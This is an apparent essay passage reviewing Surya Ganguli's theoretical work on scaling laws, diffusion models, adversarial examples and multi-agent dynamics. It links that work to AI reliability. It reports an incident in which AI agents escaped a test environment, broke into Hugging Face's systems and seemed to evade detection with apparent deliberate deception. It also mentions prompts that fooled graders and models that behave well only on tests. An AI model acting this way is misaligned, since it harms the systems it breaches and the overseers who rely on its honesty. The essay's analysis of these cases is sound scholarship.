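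Much of the numerical gap may come from how each group treats the loss floor. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate a floor for every curve and get average data exponents of 0.36 to 0.51 on real text. They warn that leaving the floor out can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Cagnetta and colleagues fit straight lines to the logarithm of the raw loss, which amounts to assuming a floor of zero. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore criticise them for this in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026).

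The criticism affects the size of the exponents more than the mechanism. If a network's loss equals the conditional entropy at its horizon, the slopes of the two raw curves should differ by a factor of 2β regardless of the floor, and they do. But the exponents 0.185 and 0.141 may describe only the range that the researchers measured. If the floor made up half of the loss, the TinyStories exponent for the loss above the floor would be about 0.37, and halving that excess would take 6.5 times the data instead of 42 times.

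Liu and colleagues have their own explanation, in which the exponent is 1/3 for many kinds of data. It starts from attention, the part of a transformer that decides which earlier tokens matter. To concentrate on one token, the network must give it a much higher score than the others. If s is the typical size of the scores, the remaining error falls as 1/s, so the slope that training follows falls as 1/s²:

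ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ t^(1/3) and loss − floor ∝ t^(−1/3)

Here t is training time, which grows with the data when a model reads each text once. In Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights, the fitted exponents were close to 1/3, and the scores in some attention units grew at about the predicted rate.

Both theories could be right at different stages of training. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, note that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 match early training and that the loss falls more steeply later. They suggest that the statistics of the text matter while a model's predictions are still vague, and that the 1/3 law applies once the predictions become sharp. If so, the formula that Ganguli co-wrote would describe small models better than the ones companies spend the most on.

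### Can a different network beat the limit?

In physics, systems made of different things, such as some fluids and magnets, belong to the same universality class if they share the same exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep networks also form such a class, in which the text would determine the exponent and the architecture would change only the constant in front. A better network would start from a lower loss but would still need 42 times the data to halve its excess loss on TinyStories.

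In this theory, the loss keeps falling as long as the text contains fainter and more distant links to find and the network can read far enough back. The theory adds to Ganguli's complaint about waste by explaining why the exponent is small, and it suggests that further refinements of the same kind of network may not raise it. Data pruning could still help, since it changes the text. The limit applies only to learning from a fixed body of text, so it has little bearing on models that generate their own problems and learn from checked answers.

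Evidence on whether architecture can change the exponent is mixed. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, reports that measured exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the details of the architecture, and that theory only partly explains why. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a modified architecture that learns more from the same data, but in the paper's simplified model this gain does not change the exponent. Liu and Gore also describe universality classes, but in theirs the exponents stay fixed even when the data change.

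Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, did change an exponent through architecture. They added layers to a transformer partway through training. Compared with a standard transformer, this reduced the computing needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 operations and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project 2.7 at 10^25. Ganguli's stronger claim about efficiency requires a saving that grows with scale, as this one does. But the exponent they changed is for computing power, and a network could use computing more efficiently without needing less text.

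The best hints of a better data exponent come from artificial languages. Cagnetta and colleagues point to earlier work in which convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, beat the limit on simple hierarchical data, while transformers did not. Changing the learning rule might achieve more. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026), the network predicts its own internal summaries of the text instead of the raw tokens. Wyart also worked on the scaling derivation.

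Their artificial grammar builds each sentence through L levels, with m ways to expand every symbol. A network that predicts tokens needs about m^(L+1) times the number of symbols in examples to recover the structure, because the signal from higher levels weakens as it passes down. A network that predicts its own summaries compares neighbours at every level and needs only about m³ times the number of symbols. With five levels and eight expansions per symbol, the second network needs roughly 500 times less data. Korchinski and colleagues proved the bound for a clustering algorithm and confirmed the m³ scaling in networks trained on such grammars. Real language is much less regular, and nobody has shown a similar gain on it.

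### How diffusion models make new images

The scaling theory predicts an average over a huge number of tokens. Ganguli has also tried to predict single outputs, including faulty ones. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from a puzzle: a diffusion model that learned to remove noise perfectly could only reproduce its training images.

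Given a noisy image, a perfect denoiser calculates how likely each training image is to be the original and moves the noisy image towards each one in proportion to that likelihood. As the image gets closer to one of them, that one becomes more likely, so the image moves towards it more strongly until it is an exact copy. Anything original must therefore come from a failure to learn the task perfectly. Kamb and Ganguli wanted to explain why the images produced by this failure look so sensible.

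Kamb and Ganguli found the answer in two limits on convolutional networks. Such a network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so each pixel responds only to its surroundings (locality), and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies (equivariance). They calculated the best possible denoiser under both limits. In this denoiser, each patch moves towards its own likely origin, which can be any patch of any training image. Distant parts of the picture converge on different originals, forming a new mosaic of old patches that fit together locally.

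Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect denoiser could produce only those two images, but a local one limited to 3 × 3 blocks of pixels can produce any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the block around it. These patterns include wide stripes and a vast number of irregular blotchy patterns.

The theory is a formula that produces images without training, so they could give it the same starting noise as a trained network and compare the resulting images. They did this for four collections of small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. With the best-matching convolutional network for each collection, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. They had to take one thing from the trained networks, the size of the patch at each stage, which shrinks as the image becomes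 clearer.

The formula also reproduces mistakes. Diffusion models are known for drawing the wrong number of fingers or limbs, and the networks trained on clothes drew trousers with three legs. Late in the process, each part of the image responds only to an area less than about five pixels across, so a region can turn into a trouser leg without information about how many legs are already there. This partly answers Wolfram's doubt that the simple regularities in a network will include the things people care about, because a simple theory predicts particular errors and explains their cause.

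The agreement weakens when a network can connect distant parts of an image. On the faces, one type of network had learned where each patch belonged in the picture, and a version of the theory without equivariance described it better, with a median r² of 0.90. Attention causes a larger drop. For a network with attention layers trained on the everyday objects, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory in which the network only memorises. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic that the formula predicted. Kamb and Ganguli do not yet have a theory of how attention does this, and diffusion models need attention for more complex images.

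## How theory could make AI more reliable

In the 2026 essay, Ganguli writes of a "fierce urgency" to understand AI, so that developers can make it trustworthy, robust and aligned with human needs. He used the same phrase in 2025, when he told Stanford HAI that developers try "a lot of ad hoc stuff" to give language models human values and may not have found the best way. He said parents raise children to have empathy and care about humanity, but he was not sure that training does the same for AI.

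Ganguli has said very little about catastrophic risk or regulation, and doesn't discuss either one in the essay or the 2024 talk. In the essay he calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI gets better at improving itself, "tantalizing". He is thinking of proofs, drugs and materials, but many safety researchers consider recursive self-improvement one of the main dangers.

Ganguli came closest to this subject on a panel in September 2026, which Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* reports. The panel began with a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, language models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents had worked together, and they seemed to know that people might detect them. Ganguli said that interacting models could have "whole new emergent properties" and that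 monitoring would matter more as they improve. The panel's proposals included independent testing, public oversight, and much more spending on understanding how AI behaves. The last is the one Ganguli argues for elsewhere.

Ganguli discusses safety more in his research than in his public remarks, especially in a paper on why neural networks make mistakes that no person would.

### What a network counts as a cat

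An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough that a neural network misclassifies it. Researchers discovered such examples more than a decade ago and still have no general defence. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation.

Researchers test robustness mostly on CIFAR-10, whose pictures each consist of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). An attacker may change every number by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range, and succeeds if the network then names the wrong class. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which no such change exists. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. This can only overestimate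 robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist.

The explanation depends on the perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one concept:

manifold for "cat" = all images x with p(cat | x) > 0.9

To sample it, the researchers start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the numbers in the direction that raises the network's probability of "cat" fastest. They clip any number that leaves the range from 0 to 1, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. They do this up to a million times and then measure how many dimensions the resulting images span, using the participation ratio:

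dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the images along one independent direction. If the images vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the rest, the formula gives 10. A second measure compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become almost equal as the dimension rises. In high dimensions, this second measure gives only a lower bound on the dimension.

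The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard network that classified 95% of ordinary test pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero. For real photographs of a single class, it was about 10. The second measure was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet's larger pictures, a standard network's concepts spanned more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while the photographs spanned about 20.

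The researchers call this exponential misalignment because volume grows exponentially with dimension. If each direction had only two settings, 20 directions would allow about a million pictures, and 3,060 would allow about 10^921. Nearly all the pictures that the network confidently classifies as cats look like noise to a person.

### Why every picture is close to every concept

Most points in a room are a long way from a wire stretched across it, but fewer are far from a sheet hung across it. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise with a toy model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture is

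squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + (distance beyond the ellipsoid's edge)²

The average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so two random CIFAR-sized pictures have a squared distance of about 3,072/6, or 512. Each dimension the ellipsoid spans lowers this distance by about 1/6, as long as the ellipsoid is wide enough. In simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for ellipsoids with all 3,072.

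The toy model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3, so an attacker could not cover a squared distance of 50. Real networks are much more vulnerable than this implies. The researchers measured how far they had to move random noise to reach each network's manifolds. The squared distance fell from about 600 for the manifolds with the fewest dimensions to nearly zero for those with the most. Starting from photographs gave slightly smaller distances.

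### What the tests show

If the explanation is right, robust networks should have manifolds of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks whose robust accuracies ranged from zero to more than 70%, and a similar pattern on ImageNet. Nobody had trained these networks to have smaller manifolds.

Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, some 25 times that of photographs. A few of their concepts came closer to the ratio for photographs. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the manifolds for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and samples from them were recognisable as those animals. Samples from almost all the other manifolds still looked like noise.

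The researchers also tested CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. They looked for pictures that CLIP scored at 0.6 or more for similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". These pictures formed a manifold spanning more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. The manifold for a control caption of random letters was just as large, so the size has nothing to do with what bedrooms look like. But real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple caption, so this definition excludes most photographs of bedrooms from CLIP's "bedroom" manifold. The test shows that CLIP gives very high scores to nonsense, which is worrying, but it is a poor way to compare how CLIP and people classify bedrooms.

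The main result has a similar problem. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,060, the same as the standard network's value for "cat". The sampling starts with noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough to make it confident, the samples are still almost pure noise, so their measured dimension will be high. A high dimension and a short distance then partly measure the same weakness, so the link between them is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems.

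The 0.9 threshold may exaggerate the pattern too. Robust networks are usually only 60 to 70% confident about real photographs they classify correctly, so the noise has to change more before they reach 90%. That alone could lower the measured dimension. Matching each network's threshold to its usual confidence could test this.

One of the 18 networks poses a problem for the theory. It had a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its manifolds had participation ratios from about 1,400 to 3,016, and its samples all looked like noise. A network can evidently become considerably more robust while its concepts still fill much of the space. Salvatore and colleagues could reply that full robustness requires lower dimension, as their title says, but no network is fully robust yet.

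Testing more networks of the same kind would not establish whether smaller manifolds make a network robust, because the evidence would still be a correlation. Training on adversarial examples, the usual defence, may separately make a network robust and shrink its manifolds. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data that predict the class but that people cannot see. A network that stopped using those patterns might also end up with smaller manifolds. The decisive experiment would be to shrink the manifolds directly during training and test whether the network becomes more robust. This should be possible because, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, training can change the dimension of a manifold, though not the number of pixels.

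### From pictures to values

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment, the task of making AI behave as people intend. They argue that in both cases developers want good behaviour across an exponentially large space of inputs but can train and test on only a tiny part of it. Ten years of work has not solved adversarial examples in image recognition, so getting values right across every possible text may be even harder.

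The comparison is strongest when someone deliberately looks for bad inputs. Random noise almost never appears in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Ganguli and Atsushi Yamamura showed in 2024 that prompts designed this way could fool language models into giving better grades. Salvatore and colleagues expect that language models also give confident predictions after exponentially many strings of gibberish, though they have not measured this.

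The argument is weaker for a model that understands its input and does the wrong thing anyway. As far as anyone has reported, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had not mistaken one thing for another. Their behaviour raises questions about goals and incentives, which the dimension of a perceptual manifold does not measure. A complete solution to adversarial examples would make AI harder to trick, but it might do nothing to prevent a model from deceiving people when no one has tricked it.

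### Explaining a network after training

For that problem, it would help to know what a particular network is computing. Ganguli's best example, from the 2024 talk, is a "digital twin" of the retina, a network that he and his colleagues built to predict how a real retina responds to visual input. It reproduced the results of two decades of experiments. He pointed out that this alone would only replace one system nobody understands with another.

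The researchers then analyzed the model. For any stimulus that makes one of its neurons fire, they can isolate the subcircuit responsible and explain how it works. For instance, some neurons in the retina fire when a moving object suddenly reverses direction. The model's neurons did the same, and the researchers could trace the response to part of the circuit. They repeated this for the other experiments that the model had reproduced. The explanations also led to new predictions that biologists can test on real retinas.

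In a later project, Ganguli and two colleagues built a model of the epileptic brain, worked out how it behaved, and used that understanding to calculate signals that would control the strength of its seizures. The same signals then worked in a real brain, according to the Ganguli essay. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened and got the result they expected.

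The retina work also answers part of LawrenceC's criticism that theories of averages cannot audit a particular network, since it explains individual responses. But someone has to build and train the network first, so the work is closer to dissection than to the predictive physics Ganguli usually talks about. The retina is also an unusually easy case, with a few layers, a fairly well-defined job, and twenty years of biologists' results to check the model against. Nobody has a comparable list of situations in which a language model might deceive its users, and an auditor would need to find the subcircuits for situations no one had thought to test.

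### Predicting groups of agents

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), which Ganguli co-wrote, presents the theory closest to the Hugging Face incident. It treats a group of language models as physicists treat a magnet. In a form of coarse-graining, it ignores what happens inside each model and represents the model as a single yes-or-no vote.

They put 32 agents in each group, gave every agent its own expertise or personality, and linked some pairs as friendly or unfriendly. The agents discussed a maths problem or a political statement for eight rounds, each time reading their neighbours' latest messages and voting again. In the textbook version of the magnet model, an agent's chance of voting yes is

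p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2F/T))

F is the pressure on the agent, the sum of its own leaning and its neighbours' votes, with unfriendly neighbours' votes counted in reverse. T is the "temperature", or the amount of randomness. If F is 1, the agent votes yes 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 55% of the time at 10. Below a critical temperature, the agents' opinions line up, as the atoms in a magnet do.

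El and colleagues fitted an extended version of the model to the agents' votes. Given only the opening opinions, it predicted how groups would vote on new questions better than the standard alternatives, and it worked for kinds of network it had not been fitted to. The fitted temperatures were below the critical value, which explains why agents that began with weak opinions became more certain. Agents with the correct answer to a maths problem had the most influence, so discussion made groups more accurate on average. On political statements, discussion often moved groups to the right.

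A developer could use such a model to predict which groups are likely to develop errors or biases through discussion. But the setup was very different from the incident that worried the panel. Small models chose between two answers over a fixed number of rounds, and none had a computer to break into or a reason to hide what it was doing.

### Safety work without a theory

Engineers have made some AI systems more reliable without a theory of this kind. According to Salvatore and colleagues, the leading defence against adversarial examples is still to train on them, and some of the best current versions also train on images made by diffusion models. The best of the four networks whose samples they show has a robust accuracy of 71%, compared with zero for a standard network. Nobody designed it with perceptual manifolds in mind.

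This weakens the claim that developers need to understand AI before they can make it safer. An engineer who can measure a failure can try one remedy after another and keep whatever works, much as a model can reach a theorem by guessing when a proof checker tests each attempt. What Ganguli calls "ad hoc stuff" may therefore improve without help from physics. But trial and error needs a failure that someone has already described well enough to measure, and even then the 71% network gets almost three in ten test pictures wrong under attack. Trial and error could also pass a model that had learned to behave well only on the tests.

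The Hugging Face incident gives him better support. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later published forensic reports on it. According to Stanford HAI, Rob Reich, a political scientist on the September panel, said he was most worried by the behavior in those reports that looked like deliberate deception. He saw "genuine cause for concern" because no mature science explains how the most advanced models behave.

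That is very close to Ganguli's complaint that the engineering has outrun the science, but the missing science may not be his. Independent testing and greater transparency, which the panel also discussed, might expose such behaviour sooner, and neither requires a theory of learning. To help an evaluator, a theory would have to provide a measurement that differs between a safe model and one that only appears safe. The exponent formula succeeded on small models, but it predicts only how well a model will guess the next word. The dimension of a perceptual manifold is closer to what an evaluator needs, because it can be measured without a list of known attacks, but so far it applies only to pictures.

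Time may be the bigger problem, because models are improving fast. Researchers have been unable to explain adversarial examples for more than a decade, even though anyone can test an idea on small images in an afternoon. If a theory of how language models acquire values takes as long, developers will be relying on ad hoc methods for models far more capable than today's.
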